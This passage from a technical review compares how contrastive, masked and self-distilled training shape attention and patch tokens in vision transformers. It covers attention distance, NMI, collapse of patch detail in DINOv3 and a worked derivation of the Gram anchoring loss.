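|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both attend mostly to patch 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 8 pixels | 0 |
| Both attend evenly | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 8 pixels | 0 |
| Each attends mostly to itself | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 1.6 pixels | 0.53 |
| Each attends mostly to the other | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.1 | 14.4 pixels | 0.53 |

The last two patterns have the same NMI but very different distances, so NMI does not measure locality. *Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (2026) nevertheless uses mutual information as a proxy for locality. *Growing to See* (2026) treats NMI only as a measure of query dependence, which fits the example better.

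Most of MoCo v3's attention did not depend on the query, and its NMI was far below SimMIM's in the later layers. The exceptions were a few heads in the third layer whose attention depended almost completely on the query. Their NMI was close to 1, which raised that layer's average to SimMIM's level or above.

Park and colleagues found the same split in other networks, with DINO resembling MoCo v3, and BEiT and MAE resembling SimMIM. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* (2022) compared the attention heads within each layer and found that differences between them almost disappeared in the last three layers of MoCo v3 and DeiT, a vision transformer trained with labels. SimMIM's heads stayed different in every layer. Contrast between images is probably not the cause, because DINO has no non-matching pairs and DeiT has no pairs at all, but MoCo v3, DINO and DeiT all have an image-level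 loss.

A masked objective does not guarantee attention that depends on the query. *Keypoint Aware Masked Image Modelling* (2024) reports an NMI near zero for a variant of SimMIM, with attention distances between 99.57 and 99.97 pixels. Uniform attention over a 192 × 192 image with 16-pixel patches has an average distance of 99.8 pixels. If the variant was tested at that size, its attention was close to uniform, unlike the object-shaped attention of MoCo v3.

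### What collapsed attention does to tokens

If every query has the same attention weights, a head produces the same output for every token. The layer then adds the same vector $c$ to all 196 patch tokens. The residual connection preserves the differences between tokens, since $(z_i + c) - (z_j + c) = z_i - z_j$, but the tokens' directions become more alike. For example, the tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Adding (3, 3) to both gives (4, 3) and (3, 4), which have a cosine similarity of 0.96.

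Park and colleagues plotted one image's tokens before and after attention. In the last layer of MoCo v3, attention shifted all the tokens as a group. In the first layer of SimMIM, it moved them by different amounts and spread them out. In the later layers, tokens at different positions were also more similar in MoCo v3 than in SimMIM.

Singular values measure how far a set of vectors spreads along successive perpendicular directions. The layers of MoCo v3 barely increased this spread among the tokens of one image, and sometimes reduced it. But the spread between images, measured after averaging each image's tokens into one vector, grew strongly with depth. SimMIM showed the reverse, except in its last few layers, where the spread among an image's tokens fell. MoCo v3's pattern would arise if every token in an image shifted by the same amount and that amount differed between images. Such a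 shift would help a linear probe separate images but not patches.

The Fourier analysis is harder to interpret. It treats the grid of tokens as an image and compares the strength of its highest and lowest spatial frequencies. High frequencies were relatively weaker in MoCo v3 than in SimMIM, and Park and colleagues concluded that MoCo v3 relies on shapes while SimMIM relies on textures. But the lowest frequency is the component shared by all positions, so adding $c$ to every token changes only that component. The result may therefore partly reflect the same collapse, with the fine detail still present.

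Tests on altered images support the claim about shape and texture more directly. Park and colleagues ran linear probes on images whose textures had been replaced, and MoCo v3's predictions followed the shape more often than SimMIM's. High-frequency noise also lowered SimMIM's accuracy more than MoCo v3's. Both gaps narrowed after fine-tuning.

### Early layers, late layers and a combined loss

Linear probes classified images more accurately from SimMIM's early layers than from MoCo v3's, but less accurately from its late layers. SimMIM's accuracy fell towards the end of the network, and even its best layer was less accurate than MoCo v3's best. Park and colleagues attribute the fall to SimMIM's lack of a separate decoder. MAE has one, and its later encoder layers, except the last, kept their high frequencies. Those layers also had lower NMI than SimMIM's, so SimMIM is a somewhat extreme example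 of masked training.

The researchers tested which layers matter for fine-tuning by resetting some of them to random weights before fine-tuning began. Resetting early layers hurt SimMIM much more than MoCo v3, while resetting late layers hurt SimMIM little. They ran each setting once.

They also limited how far MoCo v3's attention could reach. Smaller windows lowered its linear-probe accuracy but raised its accuracy after fine-tuning. This is better evidence about attention range than comparing two released networks, because the objective stays the same.

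The last experiment trained one network on both losses, $L = (1-\lambda)L_{\mathrm{SimMIM}} + \lambda L_{\mathrm{MoCo}}$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, attention depended on the query in the early layers and much less in the late ones. This network beat both single-loss networks on ImageNet, with a linear probe and after fine-tuning, and did so on two other benchmarks:

| Loss | Species classification, iNaturalist 2018 (% correct) | Segmentation, ADE20K (% overlap) |
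|---|---|---|
| SimMIM only | 62.1 | 35.4 |
| Combined, $\lambda = 0.2$ | 68.8 | 42.2 |
| MoCo v3 only | 66.2 | 39.7 |

In the segmentation column, MoCo v3 beat SimMIM by 4.3 points. Segmentation needs an answer for every region, so this result fits badly with Park and colleagues' own argument that contrastive training is unsuitable for dense tasks because the tokens are too similar. They cite better object detection by fine-tuned masked models as evidence.

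### Six kinds of supervision

Walmer, Suri and colleagues, in *Teaching Matters*, compared six ViT-B/16 networks, each trained with a different method. In the last layers, the networks trained with labels, CLIP, DINO and MoCo v3 had only long-range heads, while those trained with MAE and BEiT had a mixture of short- and long-range heads. This agrees with Park and colleagues. But all six networks had many long-range heads in their first layers and shorter attention distances around layers 3 to 6, so attention does not simply become more global with depth.

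The researchers also centred each patch's attention map on that patch (the query), then averaged the maps over 5,000 images. Some heads attended to the query's own position, some to its neighbourhood, and some along its row or column. Others attended to a fixed offset from the query, such as just above it. All six networks had these offset heads, which would let them detect that one feature lies above or beside another.

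They then tested the frozen tokens on tasks that need no further training. The table gives each network's best score, with the layer that produced it in brackets. The two dense tasks are following an object's outline through a video and finding matching points on two objects of the same kind.

| Training | Image class (% correct) | Video outlines (0 to 1) | Matching points (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
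| Labels | 83.8 (12) | 0.59 (8) | 28.6 (9) |
| CLIP | 75.8 (12) | 0.60 (9) | 30.7 (8) |
| DINO | 76.1 (12) | 0.60 (12) | 28.3 (9) |
| MoCo v3 | 71.6 (12) | 0.61 (11) | 25.9 (9) |
| MAE | 45.2 (12) | 0.54 (12) | 22.7 (11) |
| BEiT | 26.8 (8) | 0.58 (9) | 24.1 (8) |

MoCo v3 scored best on video outlines and beat both masked networks at point matching. Patch tokens can therefore still be useful for dense tasks when attention collapses, presumably because the residual connections preserve the differences between tokens.

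*Teaching Matters* also averaged the tokens within each object or object part, grouped these averages without labels, and checked whether the groups matched the true categories. The masked networks did worst on both objects and parts, though the gap was smaller for parts. Apparently, a token can represent its patch's position and texture well without reliably indicating which part of an object the patch shows.

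### Objective and architecture

*Objectives Matter* (Shekhar, Bordes and colleagues, 2023) used CKA to compare the layers of MoCo v3, DINO and MAE, all ViT-B/16. MoCo v3 and DINO were very similar until the last three layers, and MAE differed from both. The first quarter of MAE's layers corresponded roughly to the first half of MoCo v3's. Within each layer, the attention and normalisation steps differed most and the MLPs least.

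They then tested whether the objective matters more than the architecture by adding convolutional networks, an older design that processes images with small sliding filters. A vision transformer and a convolutional network that both learned by matching views were more similar than two vision transformers with different kinds of objective. The evidence is weaker for reconstruction objectives. For layers at similar depths, models that shared a reconstruction objective had about the same similarity scores as models that shared an architecture. The shared objective gave higher scores only for layers further apart.

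Some of the CKA results also conflict with *Teaching Matters*, which found that MAE's final patch tokens were highly similar to those of MoCo v3 and DINO. The results may differ partly because *Teaching Matters* compared only final outputs, with CLS and patch tokens separate, whereas Shekhar and colleagues compared steps throughout the network. CKA is sensitive to a few extreme vectors, which is another reason not to put much weight on either result.

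The probes give clearer evidence about where class information sits. Shekhar and colleagues trained linear probes on the CLS token from the last layer alone and from all twelve layers together:

| Network | Last layer (% correct) | All layers (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 77.8 | 77.2 |
| MoCo v3 | 76.3 | 75.8 |
| MAE | 67.7 | 70.1 |

Including earlier layers did not improve accuracy for DINO and MoCo v3, but raised MAE's by 2.4 points. Replacing the linear probe with a three-layer one also raised MAE's accuracy by 1.3 points, so its last CLS token holds some class information that a linear probe misses. In the final layers, the gap in class information between MAE and the other two was smaller for the patch tokens than for the CLS token. This fits the gradient-based prediction that an image-level loss concentrates class information in the token it trains.

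On object detection with frozen networks, MAE reached an average precision of 30.3, compared with 28.8 for MoCo v3. Its advantage came from small objects (18.7 to 15.5), while MoCo v3 was slightly better on large ones. This seems to contradict the dense-task results in *Teaching Matters*, but that paper matched tokens by similarity, whereas here the researchers trained a large detector on top of the frozen features. A trained detector can pick out directions in the tokens that carry local detail, while similarity matching gives most weight to whatever information dominates the tokens.

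Fine-tuning with labels removed much of the difference by making MAE's layers resemble those of pretrained MoCo v3. After fine-tuning, earlier layers no longer improved the probe.

### A theory of the collapse

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers*, proved that the two objectives lead to different attention patterns in a simplified setting. Their images come from several clusters. Each cluster divides the $P$ patches into areas, and all patches in one area have the same content: a feature vector belonging to that area, multiplied by a random strength. The feature vectors are perpendicular to each other. One large "global" area has on the order of $P^{\kappa_c}$ patches and each "local" area on the order of $P^{\kappa_s}$, where $\kappa_c$ is above one half and $\kappa_s$ is at most one half. The information gap

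$$\Delta = (1-\kappa_s) - 2(1-\kappa_c)$$

measures how strongly the global area dominates. For a sense of scale, 196 patches with $\kappa_c = 0.9$ and $\kappa_s = 0.3$ give a global area of about 116 patches, local areas of about 5, and $\Delta = 0.5$. With $\kappa_c = 0.6$, the global area has only about 24 patches and $\Delta = -0.1$.

The network has one attention head. Under the masked loss, it has to predict the content of a hidden patch $p$. Only the visible patches in the same area contain that content, so attention to any other area adds error. Huang and colleagues prove that training brings the attention from $p$ to its own area arbitrarily close to 1, for both local and global areas. When $\Delta$ is positive, patches in local areas learn this in two phases. First their attention to the global area falls, then their attention to their own area grows.

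The contrastive loss compares two versions of an image with different patches hidden, and averages the outputs of all patches before comparing. The similarity of the two versions is

$$\frac{1}{P^2}\sum_{p,p'}\sum_i a_{p,i}\,a'_{p',i}$$

where $a_{p,i}$ is the total attention from patch $p$ to the visible patches of area $i$ in one version, and $a'$ is the same quantity in the other. This sum is large when all patches attend to the same area, wherever they are themselves. Training starts from uniform attention, so the largest area already receives the most attention and gets the strongest gradient. By the end, every patch attends almost only to the global area. The result holds even for negative $\Delta$, when that area is only moderately larger than the others.

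The argument gives a plausible reason for the collapse, but its setting is much simpler than a real vision transformer, with one layer, no MLP, no residual connection, and value vectors that are just the patch contents. The two networks also differ in more than their loss, because queries depend on position and content in the masked network but only on position in the contrastive one. Without residual connections, identical attention makes the outputs for all patches identical, whereas residual connections in a real network keep the tokens different. The theorem therefore describes where patches attend and does not imply that contrastive training erases local information.

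Huang and colleagues also point out that patches with a long attention distance could each attend to a different distant area, so a long distance does not show that they attend to the same thing. They propose listing the coordinates of the patches each query attends to most and averaging the distance between these lists. In the last layer, the lists varied more in MAE than in MoCo v3, DINO and DeiT. The measure depends on order, so two queries that attend to the same patches in a different order count as different.

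### Does MAE attend locally?

Shrivastava, Rameshan and Agnihotri (2026) report a conflicting result in *Robust Representation Learning in Masked Autoencoders*. On 100 ImageNet images, every head in every layer of MAE's ViT-B encoder had an average attention distance of about 80 to 120 pixels. On images from another dataset, the distances were at or above the top of this range. They conclude that MAE attends globally from the first layer, and suggest that heavy masking forces it to attend beyond the missing neighbours.

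At this image size, uniform attention spans an average of about 117 pixels, and attention from every patch to the centre of the image averages about 86. The reported range therefore includes both uniform attention and complete collapse onto a central object. It excludes heads that attend mainly to adjacent patches, which would average around 16 to 23 pixels.

The choice of model does not explain the conflict. Park and colleagues mainly compared contrastive models with SimMIM, but they also measured MAE and found shorter attention distances than in MoCo v3 and DINO. *Teaching Matters* studied the released MAE ViT-B/16 and found several kinds of local head, including one in the second layer that attends almost entirely to its own position and so should have an attention distance close to zero. If both studies used the same weights, at least one of them must be wrong.

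Masking does not explain the long distances either. Shrivastava and colleagues found them with no patches masked, and *Teaching Matters* also used complete images. MAE has no high-norm tokens, so they cannot be drawing attention from across the image.

All three studies define attention distance the same way, but an error in computing it could produce such numbers. The code from He and colleagues masks patches by shuffling the list of tokens and dropping the end of it, and it still shuffles when masking is set to zero. Anyone who then computed distances as if the tokens were in grid order would get about 117 pixels for a head that puts no attention on the query itself, and about 82 for one that puts 30% there, no matter where the rest of the attention went.

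This explanation is a guess. Shrivastava and colleagues do not discuss token order, and shuffling would not hide a head in which each token attends only to itself. But they took their comparison plot for a standard vision transformer from Dosovitskiy and colleagues instead of measuring one, so they could not check for mistakes against a second network. Until someone repeats the measurement, the evidence for local heads in MAE is stronger.

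Their claim about the first layers has more support. *Teaching Matters* found many long-range heads in those layers in all six networks. *Self-Guided Masked Autoencoder* (2025) found very low NMI in MAE up to about the fourth layer, so early attention hardly depends on the query. It also found that MAE's attention distance is longest in the second-last layer. This is compatible with Park and colleagues' result, since MAE's longest distances can still be shorter than MoCo v3's. In a larger MAE, *UNIP* (2025) found that NMI first fell with depth and then rose, and attributed the rise to local attention in the later layers.

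Shrivastava and colleagues' other results do not depend on patch positions. They projected tokens from ten classes onto a plane, and the classes began to separate around layers 9 and 10, even for single patch tokens. MAE's patch tokens evidently pick up some image-level information, although no loss term requires it. With only ten images per class, however, some clusters may reflect individual images rather than classes.

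### What else differs between the networks

Most of these studies compare released networks, which differ in training data and training length as well as objective. In *Teaching Matters*, the label-trained network was trained on a much larger version of ImageNet, CLIP was trained on captioned images, and the other four were trained on the standard ImageNet. Chen and colleagues trained the ViT-B version of MoCo v3 for 300 passes through ImageNet, while Xie and colleagues trained SimMIM for 800. Park and colleagues tested other model sizes using networks trained for only 100 passes.

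The effects of image alterations are harder to separate from those of the objective, because contrastive training depends on such alterations. Shekhar and colleagues trained an image generator on each network's CLS token to see what the token retains. With tokens from MoCo v3 and DINO, the generated objects faced either way, whereas with MAE's they always faced the same way as in the original. MoCo v3 trains on flipped copies as matching pairs, so the flips, rather than the contrastive objective itself, may explain why information about direction is missing.

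The few controlled tests show that training details can change which method ranks higher. Standard DINO beat MAE at detection with frozen features, but when Shekhar and colleagues retrained DINO without its small crops, it scored 30.0 to MAE's 30.3. They also examined MSN, which hides patches but has a loss that matches whole views of an image. Its features resembled those of MoCo v3 and DINO more than MAE's, so hiding patches is not enough to produce MAE-like features, and what the loss compares seems to matter more.

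The choice of layer also affects the results. BEiT's eighth layer was its best for classification, because its last layers act as a decoder. The label-trained network's eighth layer was its best for video outlines. Comparing last layers would therefore underrate both networks. Attention distance depends on how a study treats the CLS token, which has no position in the grid. *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* removes the token and rescales the remaining weights to sum to one. If a head puts 95% of its attention on the CLS token, its measured distance then depends entirely on the other 5%.

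## Self-distillation and the loss of local detail

DINO's loss depends only on the CLS token, yet the model became known for separating the regions of an image well. In 2021, Caron and colleagues found that the CLS token's attention in the last layer traces the outlines of objects, although the network was trained without outlines or labels. Later self-distilled models added a patch loss, grew larger and trained for longer. These changes improved image-level scores but sometimes made patch tokens less useful for distinguishing parts of an image.

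### Object outlines without labels

Caron and colleagues turned each attention map into a mask by keeping the highest-weighted patches that together held 60% of the attention. They then measured the mask's overlap with a hand-drawn outline, meaning the area both cover divided by the area either covers. On photographs from the Pascal VOC 2012 benchmark, the best attention head of a small DINO network (ViT-S/16) reached 45.9%. A network of the same size trained with labels reached 27.3%, not far above the random baseline of 22.0%.

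Choosing the best head requires reference outlines, so a head chosen without them would probably score lower. The heads also attend to different things. In the published examples, individual heads pick out a small flag or partly hidden bushes.

Caron and colleagues tested the patch tokens separately, on the DAVIS video benchmark. They carried an object's outline forward from the first frame by finding the most similar patch tokens in each new frame, without further training. With 8-pixel patches, the small DINO network scored 69.9 out of 100 and its label-trained counterpart scored 66.0. This gap is much narrower than the one between the attention maps, so DINO's advantage seems to lie more in where the CLS token attends than in what the patch tokens contain. Patch size mattered more than the objective or the size of the network. A larger DINO network, ViT-B, scored 71.4 with 8-pixel patches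 but only 62.3 with 16-pixel ones.

Networks trained without self-distillation can also produce these outlines. *Teaching Matters* applied the same 60% rule to every layer of its six networks and found that MoCo v3, MAE and BEiT could all match DINO's overlap. The label-trained network and CLIP had much worse attention maps in their late layers, but came closer to the others in their early and middle layers. *Emergence of Segmentation with Minimalistic White-Box Transformers* (2023) obtained clear outlines from ordinary training with labels by changing the architecture.

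### Adding a patch loss at four model sizes

To find out what iBOT's patch loss adds to DINO, Weng and colleagues trained eight networks on ImageNet for 300 epochs, one with the patch loss and one without it at each of four sizes, from ViT-S (12 layers) to ViT-H (32 layers). The two networks at each size had the same data, image augmentations and optimiser settings, and all eight had four register tokens. This isolates the effect of the patch loss much better than comparing released networks would.

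The table shows how many points each score changed when Weng and colleagues added iBOT:

| Task | ViT-S | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image class, from the most similar images | +0.4 | +0.6 | +1.1 | +3.7 |
| Segmentation, VOC 2012 | +2.9 | +2.3 | +7.7 | +9.1 |
| Object detection, VOC 2007 | +1.1 | +1.7 | +9.4 | +10.1 |
| Video outlines, DAVIS | −0.8 | −6.3 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Patch matching across views, last layer | −11.8 | −16.9 | +3.3 | +4.0 |

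The patch loss improved segmentation and detection, the usual dense benchmarks, at every size. In video tracking, however, the ViT-B network with iBOT was more likely to swap the outlines of two overlapping dogs, and it was worse at finding an animal again after something had hidden it. A token that mostly encodes "dog" is good enough for segmentation, where both dogs have the same label, but tracking one dog requires information that distinguishes it from the other.

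Weng and colleagues then used two tests that need no human labels. The test of *appearance decodability* uses a linear probe to predict, from a patch's token, 122 numbers that describe the patch's pixels. These cover the mean colour, spread of colours, edge directions, strength of coarse and fine patterns, texture, and main components of the raw pixels. They fitted the probe on 10,000 images and scored it on another 10,000 by the share of variance it explained.

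The *patch matching* test takes a crop covering about a tenth of an image, enlarges it to the normal input size, and runs both the crop and the full image through the network. It then matches each patch in the crop to the patch in the full image with the highest cosine similarity. A match is correct if it falls anywhere inside the area the crop came from, so random matching would score about 10%.

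A network can do well on a linear probe and badly on a search for the most similar token. Suppose a window and the wall beside it have the tokens (1, 1) and (1, −1), where the first number stands for "building" and the second separates window from wall. Their cosine similarity is 0. If training strengthens the shared part, giving (5, 1) and (5, −1), the similarity rises to 0.92. A linear probe can still recover the second number exactly, but a similarity search is much more likely to mismatch window and wall, because a small error is enough to swap them.

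This is roughly what happened in the smaller networks. In ViT-S and ViT-B, iBOT left pixel and texture information about as decodable as before, and it made mean colour and edge direction slightly easier to decode in the last layer. But patch matching fell by 11.8 points in ViT-S and 16.9 in ViT-B. Similarity maps for ViT-B look much like the invented example. A patch on a window resembled other windows with DINO alone, but resembled most of the building with iBOT.

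The larger networks showed the reverse. Patch matching improved by 3.3 points in ViT-L and 4.0 in ViT-H, while all six kinds of appearance information became harder to decode from the last layer. The largest drops were for edge directions and texture in ViT-H. Some descriptors became slightly easier to decode from earlier layers, so a middle layer is probably the first one to try when extracting texture from a large self-distilled model.

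Judging from the gradients, iBOT's patch tokens should identify objects better than they preserve texture. This is true in the last layers of ViT-L and ViT-H, but not in the smaller networks. There, the tokens kept the appearance information, and the similarities between them changed instead.

The matching test is biased against tokens that strongly encode their position. A patch in the top left corner of the crop usually comes from somewhere else in the full image, so a token that strongly encodes "top left" will tend to match the wrong place. Better matching could therefore partly mean that tokens hold less information about their position, which is itself a kind of local information. Weng and colleagues did not run a position probe, so it is hard to say how much this affects the results.

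The effect of size is also less certain than the effect of iBOT at a given size, because Weng and colleagues trained each network once and changed other settings for the larger ones. They dropped layers at random more often when training ViT-L and ViT-H, and halved the batch size for ViT-H. The ViT-H trained with DINO alone was worse at classification than the ViT-L (74.5% against 79.4%), which suggests it trained poorly, so some of iBOT's large gains at that size may come from a weak baseline. Turning on iBOT also means hiding patches from the student, and no run separates the effect of the masking from the effect of the loss.

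### Dense scores that fall while training continues

In ViT-S and ViT-B trained with iBOT, patch matching in the last layer peaked early and then declined, while with DINO alone it mostly improved or levelled off. A similar decline, on a different measure, was the main obstacle when Meta scaled up DINOv2. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a network of 6.7 billion parameters on a collection that included 1.7 billion selected web images, keeping the learning rate constant so that they could train for as long as the results improved.

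Classification accuracy kept rising up to a million training steps, but segmentation accuracy, measured with a linear probe on the patch tokens, began to fall after about 200,000. The same happened in a smaller network, the size of DINOv2 (1.1 billion parameters). In the larger network, segmentation ended up worse than it had been early in training.

In similarity maps at 200,000 steps, the patches most similar to a chosen patch lay on the same object. By 600,000 steps, many unrelated patches were also similar to it. The cosine similarity between the patch tokens and the CLS token also rose during training. The network had four register tokens, and the norms of its patch tokens stayed stable, so this loss of local detail is a different problem from high-norm tokens, and registers do not prevent it.

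Siméoni and colleagues conclude that the patch tokens become less local because the image-level loss gradually dominates the patch loss. iBOT's targets could reinforce the change, since they come from an average of past students, but the experiments do not test this directly.

The fall in segmentation performance is stronger evidence of lost information than the patches' higher similarity to the CLS token is. A shift shared by all tokens could raise that similarity while leaving the differences between patches intact, whereas a linear probe can ignore directions that don't help classification. But the probe shows only that object categories became harder to read from single patches, not that colour or texture did.

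The decline also occurs in smaller models. *Exploring Structural Degradation in Dense Representations for Self-supervised Learning* (2025) reports it in several self-supervised methods. The paper attributes the decline in MoCo v3 to patch tokens collapsing into fewer dimensions, and in DINO to tokens of different classes becoming harder to separate. Its label-free method for choosing an earlier checkpoint raised segmentation overlap by 3.0 points on average. For anyone training their own model, this is the easiest remedy, though it gives up later gains in classification.

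Dai and colleagues trained DINOv2 on ImageNet for 800 epochs and attributed its poor segmentation to the few patches that receive most of the CLS token's attention. They argue that segmentation needs every patch to carry meaning. Their remedy mixes the teacher's CLS output into each patch's target, which should make patches more like the CLS token. If that helps segmentation, growing similarity to the CLS token is unlikely to be the whole problem, and the local detail that patches lose may matter more.

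DINOv3 and Weng and colleagues' study also seem to conflict on model size. In DINOv3, the decline appeared in long runs with models larger than ViT-L, whereas in Weng and colleagues' runs the small networks deteriorated and the large ones did not. The two studies measured different things, since segmentation improved with iBOT at every size in Weng and colleagues' study. Weng and colleagues' ViT-L and ViT-H runs may also have stopped too early to show the decline. They processed about 380 million images, counting repeats, while the decline in DINOv3 began after about 820 million.

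### Deriving the Gram anchoring loss

Segmentation was good at 200,000 steps, while classification was best at the end. To preserve segmentation while the rest of the network improved, Siméoni and colleagues held only the similarities between patch tokens near their earlier values. Holding each token near its own earlier value would also have stopped it from taking on anything useful learned since.

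Scale each patch token of an image to length one and stack the $P$ tokens as the rows of a matrix $X$. The Gram matrix $XX^\top$ then has the cosine similarity $x_i \cdot x_j$ in row $i$ and column $j$. Let $X_S$ hold the student's tokens and $X_G$ the tokens of an earlier checkpoint, called the Gram teacher. The loss is the sum of squared differences between the two tables of similarities:

$$L_{\mathrm{Gram}} = \lVert X_S X_S^\top - X_G X_G^\top \rVert_F^2 = \sum_{i,j}\left(x_i\cdot x_j - g_{ij}\right)^2$$

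where $g_{ij}$ is the Gram teacher's similarity for patches $i$ and $j$. Each pair appears twice in the sum, so differentiating with respect to one token, and setting aside the scaling to length one, gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\mathrm{Gram}}}{\partial x_i} = 4\sum_j \left(x_i\cdot x_j - g_{ij}\right)x_j.$$

A training step pushes patch tokens $i$ and $j$ apart if they have become more similar than they were in the Gram teacher, and pulls them together if they have become less similar.

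This formula includes every patch, whether or not it was visible to the student, so Gram anchoring, unlike iBOT's loss, directly trains the final tokens of visible patches. These are the tokens people use after training.

Take an invented image with three patches and tokens of two numbers:

| Patch | Gram teacher | Student after long training |
|---|---|---|
| Dog's head | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Dog's body | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) |
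| Grass | (0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8) |

The grass has drifted towards the dog. The two Gram matrices are

$$X_GX_G^\top = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8 & 0\\ 0.8 & 1 & 0.6\\ 0 & 0.6 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad X_SX_S^\top = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8 & 0.6\\ 0.8 & 1 & 0.96\\ 0.6 & 0.96 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The similarity between head and body has not changed. The grass is too similar to the head by 0.6 and to the body by 0.36, so the loss is $2(0.6^2 + 0.36^2) = 0.98$. The gradient for the grass token is $4(0.6\,x_{\text{head}} + 0.36\,x_{\text{body}}) = (3.55, 0.86)$. Only the component of this gradient perpendicular to the token can rotate it. A step against that component moves the grass token in the direction (−0.8, 0.6), back towards (0, 1). The same step rotates the dog's tokens the other way.

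Now rotate all three of the Gram teacher's tokens by 90 degrees, to (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0). Every token has changed, and a loss on the squared distance between old and new tokens would be 6. But the similarities are still 0.8, 0 and 0.6, so the Gram loss is zero. In general, for any rotation or reflection $Q$,

$$(XQ)(XQ)^\top = XQQ^\top X^\top = XX^\top.$$

Conversely, two sets of tokens with the same Gram matrix differ only by a rotation or reflection. The loss therefore fixes how an image's tokens are arranged relative to one another but lets the whole set rotate or reflect. Each DINOv3 token has 4,096 numbers and a training image has 256 patches, so the set can rotate in many directions. *GramLoop* (2026) applies this property after training by rerunning a few layers of a frozen DINOv3 and using the Gram matrix to decide which of the resulting changes to accept.

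The loss limits how similar the patches can become to the CLS token, even though the CLS token does not appear in it. If two patch tokens each have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the CLS token, their similarity with each other must be at least 0.62. The head and grass patches have a similarity of 0 in the Gram teacher. If the student reproduces this exactly, the two patches can't both have a similarity above 0.71 with the CLS token.

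The freedom to rotate also has a drawback, because the loss compares patches only within one image and does not require the same rotation for every image. Suppose the network kept the original tokens for a full photograph but rotated those of a close-up by 90 degrees. Both Gram matrices would be unchanged, yet the token for the dog's head in the close-up, now (0, 1), would perfectly match the token for the grass in the full photograph. The other losses make such an extreme case unlikely, but Gram anchoring alone does not ensure that a patch keeps a recognisable token across views.

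*Consistent View Alignment Improves Foundation Models for 3D Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) tested a version that compares the Gram matrices of two views of the same scan. This version consistently improved segmentation for a convolutional network but had mixed results for a transformer.

### How much Gram anchoring improved DINOv3

Siméoni and colleagues added the Gram loss only after a million steps, when the patch tokens had already deteriorated. Every 10,000 steps, they replaced the Gram teacher with the current teacher. Dense-task scores improved within 10,000 steps of adding the loss. The Gram loss also made iBOT's loss fall faster but hardly affected DINO's, which suggests that restoring the patch tokens did not conflict much with the image-level objective.

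They also tried giving the Gram teacher images at twice the normal resolution and shrinking its grid of tokens to the student's size. Shrinking the grid averages neighbouring tokens, which smooths out irregular ones. The table compares different Gram teachers:

| Gram teacher | Image class (% correct) | Segmentation, ADE20K (% overlap) | Depth error, NYUv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 50.3 | 0.307 |
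| Step 200,000, normal resolution | 88.0 | 53.6 | 0.285 |
| Step 200,000, double resolution | 88.0 | 55.7 | 0.281 |
| Step 100,000, double resolution | 87.9 | 55.7 | 0.284 |

Gram anchoring added 3.3 points to segmentation, and doubling the teacher's resolution added another 2.1. The second gain isn't simply a return to an earlier state, because the student copies a smoother map than it would produce at its own resolution. A Gram teacher from step 1,000,000 gave worse results, as expected if its similarities had already deteriorated. Classification scores fell by 0.2 or 0.3 points.

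The finished model also beat earlier ones by large margins. The table below includes Web-DINO, an earlier attempt to scale DINOv2's method to 7 billion parameters. All three models are frozen, and higher scores are better except for depth error.

| Task | DINOv2 | Web-DINO | DINOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image class, ImageNet | 87.3 | 85.9 | 88.4 |
| Segmentation, ADE20K | 49.5 | 42.7 | 55.9 |
| Depth error, NYUv2 | 0.372 | 0.466 | 0.309 |
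| Matching points on the same object, NAVI | 60.1 | 55.0 | 64.4 |
| Matching points on objects of one kind, SPair | 56.1 | 32.2 | 58.7 |
| Finding objects without labels, VOC 2007 | 55.6 | 26.1 | 66.1 |
| Video outlines at high resolution, DAVIS | 76.6 | 69.5 | 83.3 |

Web-DINO's results show that more parameters do not guarantee better patch tokens. But DINOv3's advantage over DINOv2 can't all be due to Gram anchoring, because DINOv3 also has more parameters, more data and a different way of encoding position. The comparison of Gram teachers is a better guide to what the loss contributes.

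At finding objects in VOC 2007, the original DINO, in a small ViT-S/16 with no patch loss, surprisingly scored 61.1, well above DINOv2's 55.6. The object-finding method groups patches by their similarity, and Siméoni and colleagues attribute DINOv2's lower score partly to artifacts in its feature maps. Yet DINOv2 is excellent at segmentation with a trained probe. As in Weng and colleagues' smaller networks, good probe results did not imply that similar patches belong together.

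Siméoni and colleagues also needed Gram anchoring when they later adapted the network to larger images for 10,000 steps. Without it, dense-task scores dropped sharply. They did not use it for the smaller DINOv3 models, which are the ones most people can run. Those models learned from the finished large network as a fixed teacher, and the researchers saw no loss of consistency between patches. A fixed teacher's targets can't drift, which may be why the students did not need an anchor.

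### What depends on the choice of anchor

A Gram teacher can only pass on the similarities it has. Weng and colleagues tested how much this matters by applying Gram anchoring to their ViT-B and ViT-L networks for the last 40 of the 300 passes. The first Gram teacher was a checkpoint from pass 250, taken in one version from the same kind of network, trained with DINO and iBOT, and in the other from the network trained with DINO alone. Both versions replaced the Gram teacher with the current teacher every ten passes, so the DINO checkpoint was the anchor for only the first ten.

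In ViT-B, the choice made a large difference:

| ViT-B network | Patch matching (% correct) | Video outlines, DAVIS |
|---|---|---|
| DINO with iBOT | 24.8 | 55.5 |
| Anchored to DINO with iBOT | 30.1 | 57.6 |
| Anchored to DINO alone | 40.8 | 61.4 |

DINO alone scored about 41.7% on matching and 61.8 on video outlines. The DINO anchor therefore recovered nearly all the performance lost with iBOT on these two tests, while segmentation and detection scores changed little. In a network of this size, it seems possible to get most of the benefit of a patch loss without its main harm to local detail. Appearance decodability changed little and in mixed directions, which makes sense because iBOT had not damaged it at this size.

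The iBOT anchor may have given a weaker result partly because its checkpoint was taken too late. Patch matching in ViT-B had been getting worse since early in training, so it had probably already declined a lot by pass 250. DINOv3's best Gram teachers came from the first fifth of training. Weng and colleagues did not try an earlier checkpoint or the double-resolution teacher, so standard Gram anchoring might do better than it did in their experiment.

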